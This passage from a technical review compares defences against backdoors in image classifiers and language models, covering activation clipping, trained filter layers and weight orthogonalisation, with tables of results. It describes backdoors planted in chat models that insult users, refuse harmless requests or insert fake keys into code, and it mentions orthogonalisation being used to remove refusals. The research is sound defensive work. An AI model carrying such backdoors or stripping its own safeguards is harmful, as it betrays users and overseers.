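using the class that the original network chose. Suppose clipping reduces a stickered sign's margin for "speed limit" from 20 to 3. Both networks still choose "speed limit", but the drop of 17 is suspicious if clean images normally lose only about 1. MMDF fits a Gaussian distribution to S on the clean reference set and flags an input whose S is so large that only 0.5% of clean inputs should exceed it. Unflagged inputs keep their original label. A flagged input gets the clipped network's best choice among the other classes.

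The table shows poisoned accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with the retraining method I-BAU for comparison.

| Attack | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 14.2 | 52.1 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
| BadNets | 86.5 | 83.6 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| Blended patch | 86.9 | 85.2 | 86.9 | 82.5 |
| WaNet | 78.2 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| InputAware | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Label-consistent | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 57.0 |
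| Average | 71.9 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 78.7 |

The clipping methods used 50 clean images per class, 500 in total, according to *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023). That companion paper reports the same results as the MMAC paper but identifies the network as ResNet-32 rather than ResNet-18.

MMAC's advantage over MM-BM comes almost entirely from the chessboard attack. On the other five attacks, MMAC averages 84.1% and MM-BM 83.4%. MMAC is unreliable even on the chessboard attack, where its poisoned accuracy had a standard deviation of 32 points across the attacked networks. It is also slower, taking about 274 seconds to process a ResNet-18, compared with 25 for MM-BM. A defender who expects a small patch therefore gains little from MMAC, but one who knows nothing about the trigger has good reason to accept the longer running time and add MMDF.

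MMDF's better recovery comes with false alarms. A false alarm on a correctly classified image always causes an error, because MMDF rules out the original label. On networks with no backdoor, MMDF reduced average clean accuracy from 91.41% to 88.99%. It changes the label only when it flags an input, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 2.4% of the clean images, nearly five times the intended rate of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set may not give an accurate distribution for S.

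With five clean images per class, MMDF recovered 87.6% of BadNets images on GTSRB and 57.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is less poor than it looks, because the network classified only 66.2% of clean images correctly before the defence. Recovery was again less predictable for chessboard images, averaging 68.8% on GTSRB with a standard deviation of nearly 28 points.

### Tightening every layer with UNIT

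A simpler approach is to clip every neuron at the same number of standard deviations above its average on clean inputs. Cheng and colleagues tried this against DFST, an attack whose trigger gives the whole image a sunlit look. With the cut-off at 3.5 standard deviations, clean accuracy was about 90%, but the attack still succeeded 20% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 1.5 reduced attack success to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%.

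A single cut-off for all neurons fails because some respond mainly to the trigger, some to ordinary image content, and some to both. UNIT therefore optimises a separate bound σ_k for each neuron. Against DFST, it reduced attack success to the same 4% while keeping clean accuracy at 91.6%.

The defender first sets aside a fifth of her clean images for validation. UNIT starts each bound at the neuron's average activation plus four standard deviations, and then uses the remaining images to minimise

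(1/N) Σ_x CE(f̄(x), y) + α Σ_k |σ_k|.

Here f̄ is the clipped network, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The sum of absolute values pushes the bounds down, and α sets how strongly.

After each step, UNIT measures accuracy on the validation images. If accuracy has dropped by more than the defender's limit (2% by default), UNIT halves α. Otherwise it doubles α. Ten doublings in a row raise α from 0.001 to about 1, so the push to tighten the bounds grows quickly until accuracy drops too far. After 50 steps, UNIT uses the tightest bounds that kept accuracy within the limit.

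MM-BM fits a separate bound for each filter, and UNIT also uses individual bounds. UNIT differs mainly in that it clips all the activation layers, starts from the range seen on clean inputs, fits to the true labels and checks accuracy on images that it did not use for fitting.

In the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT against 14 attacks using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images. UNIT reduced average attack success from 98.39% to 3.20%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. SEAM, the best of seven competing methods, reduced attack success to 8.08%, with 91.48% clean accuracy. SEAM retrains the network with random labels to make it forget the backdoor, then restores its normal behaviour with correct labels.

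Adap-Blend, which trains the network to make triggered and clean features similar, was the hardest of the 14 attacks and still succeeded 15.03% of the time after UNIT. Cheng and colleagues also found UNIT less effective against Narcissus and COMBAT, two newer attacks that poison images without changing their labels. They suggest that these triggers shift activations too subtly for the bounds to separate them from clean ones.

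Cheng and colleagues tested a version of UNIT that sets an excessive activation to zero instead of lowering it to the bound. Over six attacks, average attack success was 15.2% with zeroing and 5.6% with clipping. Zeroing also reduced clean accuracy slightly more. If a neuron responds to both the trigger and the road sign, zeroing discards its evidence about the sign, whereas clipping lets it still contribute something.

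The choice of layers matters even more for some triggers:

| Attack success after UNIT (%) | All layers | First two only | Last two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Reflection | 6.6 | 74.8 | 8.0 |
| DFST | 4.0 | 76.6 | 34.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 15.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 |

Clipping only the first two layers is nearly enough to stop BadNets but does little against Reflection, which makes the image look as if another picture were reflected in it. A defender who clips all layers does not have to guess where the trigger takes effect. Clipping also adds little time. Fitting the bounds took about 20 seconds, and classifying 10,000 images took 2.86 seconds with clipping and 2.79 seconds without it.

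UNIT can run on much less data, but less reliably. With only 50 clean images in total, average attack success was 8.41% and clean accuracy was 87.57%, but Adap-Blend still succeeded 58.57% of the time and an attack using Instagram filters 21.64%. Only ten of the 50 images are available for validation, so a single extra mistake lowers measured accuracy by ten points. UNIT therefore cannot reliably keep the drop within a 2% limit, which may explain why clean accuracy fell by nearly seven points.

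The defender can partly control this trade-off by setting the allowed drop in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues varied this limit for Trojan, an attack whose trigger is designed to produce high values in selected neurons. With an allowed drop of 0.01%, attack success fell from 100% to 4.01%, and test accuracy fell by 0.65 points. Allowing a 10% drop reduced attack success to 1.12% but lowered test accuracy by 10.52 points. The defender can therefore get most of the protection against this attack with little loss of accuracy, although triggers that rely on high activations are also the easiest to clip.

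UNIT lowered clean accuracy by between 0.32 and 2.83 points on six networks without backdoors. On a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, it reduced attack success from 100% to 5.78% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.23 points.

Cheng and colleagues did not report poisoned accuracy, compare UNIT with MM-BM or MMAC, or test the chessboard trigger, which is clipping's most obvious weakness. The low attack success rates therefore do not show that UNIT is the best clipping method.

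### Upper and lower bounds in text classifiers

In a text classifier, a trigger can be a rare word, a whole sentence, a writing style or a grammatical structure. Earlier defences were designed to find and delete trigger words. ONION deletes words that make the text less fluent, and AttDef deletes words that have too much influence on the prediction. Neither works well against a style or a grammatical structure, because there is no particular word to delete.

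Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, clip activations instead. They work with BERT, a transformer that turns text into numerical features through a series of blocks. The outputs of these blocks can be negative, so BadActs needs both a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. Wang and colleagues had already used lower bounds with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets some negative values through. BadActs looks for the narrowest intervals that preserve accuracy:

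minimise Σ_ℓ ‖u_ℓ − l_ℓ‖ subject to clean accuracy ≥ π.

The difference u_ℓ − l_ℓ gives the interval widths at block ℓ, and π might allow accuracy to drop by up to 3% from its original value. In practice, BadActs minimises the same squared differences in scores as MM-BM, plus λ times the sum of the interval norms. The added term pulls the upper bounds down and the lower bounds up.

To avoid changing clean texts unnecessarily, BadActs first runs a detector. For each neuron, it calculates the mean and standard deviation on clean texts and treats any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as abnormal. If the neuron in the earlier example has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its normal range is −1 to 2, so 7 is abnormal and 1.9 is not. The detector's score is the share of neurons with normal values, so a low score is suspicious.

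Yi and colleagues set a strict threshold, at which the detector flags 20% of clean validation texts, because missing a trigger does more harm than clipping unnecessarily. Across all the attacks, the detector rated a randomly chosen triggered text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 95.80% of the time. The figure for the best competing detector was 86.09%.

The experiments covered four datasets: SST-2 and Yelp, which contain positive and negative reviews, HSOL, which contains offensive and inoffensive posts, and AG News, which has news articles on four topics. Each dataset had four attacks. One inserted rare words such as "cf", another inserted the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", a third rewrote the text in the style of the Bible, and a fourth gave it a fixed grammatical structure. On average, BadActs compared with the word-deleting defences as follows, in percent:

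| | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 88.09 | 24.40 | 75.14 |
| AttDef | 88.90 | 28.42 | 71.23 |
| BadActs | 93.10 | 73.71 | 23.90 |

The paper misprints the attack success rate for the syntax attack on SST-2 as 51.21%, the same figure it gives for poisoned accuracy. SST-2 has only two classes, so every triggered text gets either the target label or its true label, and the two rates must add up to 100%. Attack success should therefore be 48.79%, which is also the only value consistent with the printed average of 23.90%.

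BadActs is weaker against style and syntax attacks than the overall average suggests. The next table averages the results for each attack over the four datasets, using the corrected value. The last column gives the accuracy of networks without a backdoor on the same triggered texts, which shows how much the rewriting alone makes the texts harder to classify.

| Trigger | AttDef, poisoned accuracy | BadActs, poisoned accuracy | BadActs, attack success | No backdoor |
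|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 70.3 | 88.7 | 9.9 | 93.9 |
| Inserted sentence | 26.6 | 82.5 | 15.5 | 90.7 |
| Biblical style | 10.0 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 79.8 |
| Sentence structure | 6.8 | 61.5 | 34.6 | 76.1 |

BadActs defends far better than AttDef against the style and syntax attacks, but both attacks still succeed against it about a third of the time. Rewriting the texts explains only some of these failures, because a network without a backdoor classifies more of the rewritten texts correctly than BadActs does, by 17.6 percentage points for the biblical-style texts and 14.5 for the syntax texts.

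The detector causes some of this loss. For the style attack on HSOL, poisoned accuracy was 52.70% with the detector and 63.56% when BadActs clipped every text, close to the 66.21% of a network without a backdoor. The detector had apparently missed many triggered texts that clipping could have repaired. For the same attack on SST-2, clipping every text raised poisoned accuracy only from 42.32% to 46.27%, far below the 80.37% of a network without a backdoor, so the clipping itself was inadequate.

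Averaged over all datasets and attacks, clipping every text reduced clean accuracy from 93.10% to 90.71% and raised poisoned accuracy only from 73.71% to 75.28%. The loss was concentrated in SST-2, where clean accuracy averaged 89.7% without a defence and 83.8% when BadActs clipped every text. On HSOL, clipping every text made almost no difference to clean accuracy. A defender should therefore measure the loss on her own task before deciding whether she needs the detector.

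Three of the four datasets have only two classes, so any text the model no longer assigns to the target class automatically gets the right label. Only AG News tests whether BadActs restores the right label when several other classes remain. On that dataset, BadActs recovered the right label for 72.51% of the texts with the syntax trigger and left 11.84% in the target class, so about 16% got another wrong label.

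### Later versions of clipping

All of these results date from 2022 to 2024 and come from the groups that developed the methods. They include the tests of UNIT and BadActs against attackers who suppress abnormal activations. Later papers have mostly adapted the idea to new settings, so they give limited evidence about how well the original methods hold up.

*PAD-FT* (2024) selects apparently clean examples from the available data and fits upper bounds on activations to them, so the defender does not need a separate clean set. If poisoned examples get through the selection, they can raise the bounds enough to let the trigger's large activations through. PAD-FT also fine-tunes the network, so its overall results do not measure the effect of clipping alone.

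*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) tests a modified MM-BM on networks whose neurons communicate through pulses. These networks have no ordinary activations to clip, so the modified version limits weights instead. It was generally more robust than the other supervised defences tested, but this is little evidence of how well clipping activations works in a standard image classifier.

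*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies a more closely related method to language models. It clamps the features of a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google, clamping reduced the success of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 0.6% on AG News and to 0.9% on SST-2. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.0% to 94.0% on AG News and from 96.0% to 96.7% on SST-2. These results suggest that limiting internal features can work in models much larger than BERT, at least against simple word triggers. They do not show that the bounds BadActs fits to individual neurons would work equally well in those models.

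## Inserting a small trained filter layer into a frozen network

Clipping treats each neuron separately, so it can miss a trigger that shifts many activations slightly. A layer that combines activations can respond to the pattern they form together. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) inserts one such layer into a backdoored image classifier and trains it to suppress the trigger's features and let ordinary ones through. The name comes from the optical polarizer, which lets through light waves with some orientations and blocks the others.

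Like clipping, the filter needs only a clean reference set and can run on every image. However, it learns from artificial substitutes for the trigger, so it may fail if the real trigger changes the features differently.

### How a filter differs from subtraction

In an image classifier, the features at each position of the image are a list of numbers, one per channel. The filter replaces this list h with

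Wh + c,

where the matrix W mixes the channels and c adds a constant to each. Zhu and colleagues build it from a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same W at every position, followed by batch normalisation.

If the trigger adds b(x) to the features, it changes the filter's output by W b(x). The defender therefore wants a W that shrinks every b(x) to nearly zero and leaves ordinary features nearly unchanged. In an invented example with two channels, the trigger raises both channels by 2 in the first image and by 4 in the second. The filter subtracts the average of the two channels from each.

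| Clean features | Triggered features | After subtracting the average shift, (3, 3) | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |
| (−2, 2) | (2, 6) | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

The filter removes the right amount from each image, whereas subtracting (3, 3) removes too much from one and too little from the other. The filter also leaves the clean features (1, −1) unchanged because their average is already zero, while subtraction would turn them into (−2, −4). The defender therefore does not need a detector to use the filter.

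This works only because the clean features in the example always average zero. If stop signs and warning signs had different averages, the filter would erase that difference along with the trigger.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* classifies the filter as a kind of pruning that scales each channel. But scaling cannot combine channels. Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler layer with one weight and one constant per feature. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it left average attack success at 70.2%, compared with 1.7% for the full filter. The simpler layer's random starting weights may explain part of the gap.

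### One trained layer and a frozen network

This method trains only the filter and keeps every weight of the original network fixed, which is why *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working "without requiring model retraining". The defender can also remove the filter to restore the original network.

For PreActResNet18, the 2023 version puts the filter before the third of the four main convolutions in the last stage. With the usual 512 channels there, W has 512² = 262,144 weights, and batch normalisation adds 1,024 parameters. The total is about 2.4% of the network's 11 million weights, but far more than the few hundred bounds that MM-BM fits.

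Training fewer weights requires less clean data, but it doesn't always save much time, because each training step still runs images through the whole network and computes gradients through the frozen layers. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, training the filter took 55 seconds, and retraining the whole network with I-BAU took 57 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, the filter took 332 seconds and I-BAU took 887.

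*REFINE* also keeps the backdoored network fixed, but it trains a module to transform the input image and remap the output labels instead of correcting internal features.

### Making substitutes for the unknown trigger

Zhu and colleagues start the filter as the identity, which returns its input unchanged, and train it on unaltered clean images for five epochs, or passes through the data. For each batch after that, they repeat four steps:

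1. For each image, take the wrong class with the highest score as a guess at the attacker's target.
2. Search for a small change to the image that makes the filtered network choose that class.
3. Compute the loss on the original images and the changed ones.
4. Adjust the filter's weights to reduce the loss.

The change found in step 2 is an adversarial perturbation, a small alteration computed from the network's gradients to produce a wrong label. If f̄ is the filtered network and y′ the guessed target, the search looks for the δ that solves

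minimise CE(f̄(x + δ), y′) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where ρ is 3 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 6 for Tiny ImageNet. The search starts afresh for every batch, because a change that fooled an earlier version of the filter may no longer work.

Let s_k(x) be the probability that the filtered network gives class k, and y the true class. The loss for one image is

−λ₁ log s_y(x) − λ₂ log[1 − s_y′(x + δ)] − λ₃ {log s_y(x + δ) + log[1 − max_(k≠y) s_k(x + δ)]}.

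The first term preserves the labels of clean images. The second lowers the probability of the guessed target. The third raises the probability of the true class on the changed image and lowers that of its strongest rival. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 1, 0.4 and 0.4.

Suppose the network assigns a changed stop sign probabilities of 0.2 for "stop", 0.7 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "warning", and the guessed target is "speed limit". The second and third terms add about 1.61 to the loss. If the filter changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they add only 0.08.

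The term that favours the true class matters most for Blended. With the clean-image term alone, Blended still succeeded 99.6% of the time, and adding the penalty on the guessed target reduced this only to 98.3%. Replacing that penalty with a reward for the true class reduced it to 2.0%. Training on clean images alone cut BadNets' success rate from 93.8% to 1.2%, so BadNets is a weak test of whether the substitutes resemble the real trigger.

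Some resemblance is to be expected, because a search for a small change that leads to the target class is likely to find the backdoor's shortcut. In one comparison on Blended, the features of an image changed in this way were 36.4 units from those of the triggered image, compared with 93.8 when the search aimed at any wrong class. Filters trained on these untargeted changes also worked less well. Against LF, an attack that adds a smooth pattern to the image, they left attack success at 17.2%, compared with 0.2% for the standard filter.

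The substitutes also need to vary between images if the real triggers do. Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of substitute against InputAware on another architecture, VGG19-BN, giving the defender the true target class. The attack still succeeded 96.5% of the time when a whole batch shared one change, compared with 0.02% when each image had its own.

FIRE's flagged images carry the real trigger, so it does not depend on substitutes. A defender who later obtains such images could use them to test the filter against the actual attack.

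### Choosing the filter by the predicted class

The guess in step 1 is a weak point. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* objects that the 2023 experiments do not show how often the highest-scoring wrong class is the attacker's target. In the 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues do not measure this either, but they do test the effect of a wrong guess on a CIFAR-10 network with the Trojan attack. A filter trained on changes aimed at the true target removed the backdoor steadily, but one trained on changes aimed at a different class failed. With randomly chosen classes, attack success rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when training stopped.

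Aiming at every class in turn would include the target class but make a single filter's task harder. The filter would have to suppress features that push images towards "speed limit" while keeping the features that identify real speed limit signs, and do the same for every other class.

In the class-conditional version, the network first classifies the image without the filter. If an attack has succeeded, this first label is the attacker's target class. The defender then applies a filter suited to the predicted class and uses the new label. For example, a stickered stop sign is first labelled "speed limit", so it goes through the speed limit filter, which has to distinguish real speed limit signs from other signs disguised as them. BNA chooses among its repaired copies in the same way, but only for detected target classes.

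During training, a changed image goes through the filter for the class at which its change was aimed, and a clean image goes through the filter for its true class. Zhu and colleagues built three variants:

- The replicated variant trains a separate filter for each class.
- The embedding variant adds a class-specific map to the features as an extra channel and passes everything through a small shared network.
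- The attention variant uses the class to compute a matrix that mixes the channels before a final shared layer.

The replicated variant becomes impractical with many classes. At 512 channels, 200 filters for Tiny ImageNet would have about 53 million weights, nearly five times as many as the network they protect. Training them took 504 minutes, compared with 7.5 for the embedding variant, 8.5 for the attention variant and 7.2 for the original single filter.

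These variants can add little computation at test time because they sit just before the last convolution. A defender who stores the features from the first pass only has to rerun the network from there.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound on attack success. If the original network assigns every triggered image to the target class, and the trigger changes each image by at most ρ, then the attack's success rate cannot exceed the share of images that the worst possible changes of up to ρ could send to that class. The proof is short because the trigger is itself a change of at most ρ.

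The bound probably doesn't cover all of their experiments. Their Blended attack changes an image x by 0.2(p − x), where p is a picture of Hello Kitty, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1, the change is longer than 3 whenever p and x typically differ by more than about 0.27 per value, which is likely for a cartoon laid over a photograph. The filter still stopped Blended, so the substitutes seem to work by affecting similar features even when the real trigger is larger.

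### Low attack success, but unknown recovery

In the main experiments, every defence had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success on PreActResNet18, in percent. The SSBA attack uses a neural network to hide a different faint pattern in each image.

| Attack | Clean accuracy: no defence | Single filter | Attention variant | Attack success: no defence | Single filter | Attention variant |
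|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 88.9 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Blended | 93.7 | 91.2 | 92.5 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| InputAware | 94.0 | 89.6 | 92.5 | 98.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 92.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 98.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| LF | 93.0 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 99.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| SSBA | 92.9 | 90.9 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Trojan | 93.5 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |

Conditioning on the class mainly helps preserve clean accuracy, since the single filter had already stopped most of these attacks. On GTSRB, the attention variant kept attack success below 1% for all ten attacks tested.

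On Tiny ImageNet, which was harder, the attention variant reduced average clean accuracy from 56.2% to 52.8%, but no attack succeeded more than 1.6% of the time. FT-SAM, which retrains the whole network, had a similar clean accuracy of 52.0%, but the Blended attack still succeeded against it 81.7% of the time.

The single filter's result on Blended is less stable than it appears in the table. When Zhu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training images, the attack success rate was 11.1% at 5% poisoning, 0.4% at 10% and 24.9% at 40%.

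Neither paper reports poisoned accuracy. Both combine their results into a defence effectiveness rating,

DER = ½ [1 + (drop in attack success) − (drop in clean accuracy)],

which counts a negative drop as zero and does not depend on whether triggered images get their true labels. The loss does reward the true label on the substitutes, so the filter probably recovers many images, but these results do not show how many.

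*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* independently compares 16 defences, including the single filter, and measures recovery. It reports 122,236 experiments, with as few as two clean images per class, and finds overall that most newer methods are not substantially better than two early ones. This result is about the newer methods as a group, but it is a reason to be cautious about the filter's large lead in its developers' own tests.

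The filter can also detect triggered images by flagging any image whose label it changes. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues detected 99.7% of triggered images this way, averaged over eight attacks, and wrongly flagged 5.5% of clean ones. A defender who starts with only clean images can use this method to collect the flagged inputs that FIRE needs.

### Where the filter goes and how much data it needs

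Zhu and colleagues tried the single filter at five depths in VGG19, Inception-V3 and DenseNet161, against four attacks on each. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Position | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.0 | 95.0 |
| Shallow layer | 53.7 | 32.5 |
| Middle layer | 85.9 | 40.6 |
| Third-to-last layer | 86.8 | 7.8 |
| Second-to-last layer | 86.3 | 6.0 |
| Last layer | 86.7 | 3.2 |

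They explain that a small disturbance in an early layer can grow into a large error at the output, while later features are easier to separate. In Inception-V3, a filter in an early layer reduced clean accuracy to between 10% and 19%.

This preference for late layers seems to conflict with the layer study by Ahlers and colleagues, where subtraction usually worked worse near the end of the network. Different measures may partly explain this, because that study counted correct labels, while the filter experiments measured only how often the network still predicted the target class. A defender should therefore compare several late positions by poisoned accuracy, adding artificial triggers to clean images if she has no real ones.

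The filter works with much less data than the main experiments used. With only 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, the single filter kept clean accuracy at 89.5% on a network backdoored with SSBA and reduced attack success to 9.0%. With the same 50 images, I-BAU, which adjusts the whole network, reduced clean accuracy to 67.5% and left attack success at 98.4%.

The class-conditional variants also work with 50 images, but with lower clean accuracy. Over seven attacks, average clean accuracy fell from 91.8% with 2,500 images to 88.9% with 50 for the attention variant, and from 91.7% to 86.1% for the embedding variant. Average attack success stayed low, at 3.5% and 1.2%. Results for individual attacks were less predictable, so a low average does not guarantee that the filter will stop a particular attack. With the attention variant, Trojan succeeded 20.7% of the time with 250 images but only 2.0% with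 50.

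## Removing a trigger direction from transformers and language models

The neural polarizer learns which feature patterns to suppress by training on artificial substitutes for the trigger. If the defender knows the trigger and the network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers, she can skip this training and edit the weights with a formula. After the edit, no layer can add anything to the features along the trigger direction.

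### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and small squares of the picture in an image classifier. It keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer uses these lists to compute an update, then adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention component moves information between tokens, and its MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. If h_ℓ is the stream at one token after layer ℓ, then

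h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp,

where z_attn and z_mlp are activations inside the two components, and W_attn and W_mlp are the matrices that write their results to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. Its component along a unit vector r is the sum of the components of those separate writes.

Subtracting the trigger direction r at a single layer is risky because later layers can add more of it. Suppose a trigger causes layer 4 to write 3 units along r and layer 7 to write 2 more. Subtracting 3r after layer 4 removes only layer 4's contribution. Layer 7 might write less once the stream has changed, but it might not.

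### Orthogonalising every matrix that writes to the stream

The alternative is to stop the writing. A matrix W turns an activation z into Wz, whose component along r is rᵀWz. Removing that component leaves

Wz − r(rᵀWz) = (W − r rᵀW)z,

so the defender can make the removal permanent by replacing W with

W_new = W − r rᵀW.

Because r has length 1, rᵀW_new = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0. The new matrix cannot write along r, whatever its input.

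For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and let W have columns (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their components along r are 2 and 3. Subtracting 2r from the first column and 3r from the second gives a matrix with columns (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| Input z | Output before | Component along r | Output after | Component along r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
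| (2, 1) | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

The edit removes 2, 3 or 7 units along r, depending on the input, and leaves the part of each output perpendicular to r unchanged.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists the matrices that write to the stream: the token and position embedding matrices, and the output matrices of every attention component and MLP. Editing all of these, along with any output biases, has exactly the same effect as deleting the component along r from the stream at every layer. The paper used this edit to stop chat models from refusing requests.

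Orthogonalisation removes the trigger's shift along r even when that shift is larger for some inputs than others. It needs no detector and adds no computation when the model runs, but it also changes clean inputs. If clean images average 1.5 along r and the trigger raises this to 6.5, subtracting 5 from the triggered images restores the clean average, whereas orthogonalisation sets both groups to 0. It is therefore safest when clean inputs have little component along r.

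### Thirty-three backdoored vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues compared subtraction and orthogonalisation on ViT-B-16, an image classifier with 12 transformer blocks. They used backdoored networks published with BackdoorBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. At each layer, they averaged the displacement over pairs of clean and triggered images. They then steered with this average, adding it to the features of clean images and subtracting it from those of triggered ones, and chose the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer.

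In the 33 networks where the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time, it succeeded 97.7% of the time on average. Subtracting the direction from all tokens recovered the true label for 53.8% of triggered images. Subtracting it only from the class token, an extra token whose final vector decides the label, recovered 21.3%. Orthogonalisation recovered 64.7% and cut attack success to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to subtraction, because Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune its strength or apply it at several layers.

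They wanted to test whether one direction controls the backdoor, and they had full knowledge of the trigger and the poisoned training data. They do not offer the method as a defence, because a real defender would rarely know the trigger.

It does for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, which accounts for most of the remaining 6.7%. The next table gives percentages for the CIFAR-100 networks with 5% of the training images poisoned. BadNets and WaNet were too weak at this poisoning rate to count among the 33.

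| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Poisoned accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 91 | 70 |
| Blended | 99.5 | 53.9 | 22.8 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 92 | 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 75 | 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 89 | 74 |
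| Bpp | 98.2 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 73 | 38 |
| Trojan | 99.7 | 0.0 | 55.7 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 90 | 0 |

Blended may resist the edit because its Hello Kitty pattern looks different in every part of the image. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that the network needs different features to recognise the pattern at different tokens, and a single direction cannot cover them all. This can't be the whole explanation, since the edit did stop Blended on CIFAR-10.

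The last two columns give recall, which appears to mean the share of clean target-class images that the network still classifies correctly. Every value is a whole number, which fits the 100 test images that CIFAR-100 has for each class. On this reading, the network repaired against Trojan recognises none of the clean images in its target class, and the one repaired against WaNet recognises only 14%. This loss barely affects overall clean accuracy because the target class is just 1% of the test set. The cause is probably the overlap that Yu found in convolutional networks between the trigger direction and the direction that identifies the target class.

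This also makes some of the attack success rates weaker evidence of repair, because no trigger can send an image to a class that the network has stopped predicting. Recovered accuracy is better evidence, and it was much higher for BadNets, at 80.7%, than for Trojan, at 55.7%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap between recovered and clean accuracy to triggers that distort the image.

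A defender without the trigger might try to estimate the direction from adversarial perturbations, the small computed changes that the neural polarizer uses as substitutes for the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the trigger direction and the feature shifts these perturbations cause, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. On CIFAR-100 networks with 10% poisoning, perturbations that sent clean images to the target class had an average similarity at the sixth layer of 0.80 for Bpp and 0.68 for WaNet, but only 0.05 for BadNets. The approach might therefore work for faint triggers spread over the image and would probably fail for patches. This is untested, because their orthogonalisation experiments all used the real trigger.

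### How NEEDLE finds a backdoor direction in a language model

NEEDLE, a method by Kim and colleagues, uses orthogonalisation as a defence. The defender needs the model's weights, the trigger and the rule for inserting it, but not the poisoned data or a clean version of the model. Another tool must find the trigger first.

Kim and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, two open chat models with about four billion weights each. They planted three kinds of backdoor. One makes the model answer "You are stupid!", another makes it refuse harmless requests, and a third makes it put a fake secret key into code it writes. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt.

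The defender estimates the direction in three steps:

1. Take 100 ordinary prompts, add the trigger to a copy of each, and let the backdoored model answer all 200.
2. At each layer, average the residual stream over every token of each response, then over the responses. Call the averages μ_t with the trigger and μ_o without it.
3. Compute the difference δ = μ_t − μ_o, remove the part that lies along μ_o, and scale the result to length 1:

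b̃ = δ − (μ_oᵀδ / ‖μ_o‖²) μ_o, b = b̃ / ‖b̃‖.

The subtraction in step 3 reduces the harm to clean inputs described above. It makes b perpendicular to μ_o, so the average ordinary response has no component along b. Setting that component to zero for every response therefore moves the triggered ones to the clean average along b. Individual ordinary responses vary around that average, so they can still lose a component along b.

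Averaging over the whole response was essential. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, Kim and colleagues cut the attack success rate to 5.5% by removing a direction estimated from all response tokens. When they estimated the direction from the last prompt token instead, the attack still worked every time, and with the first response token it worked 78.5% of the time.

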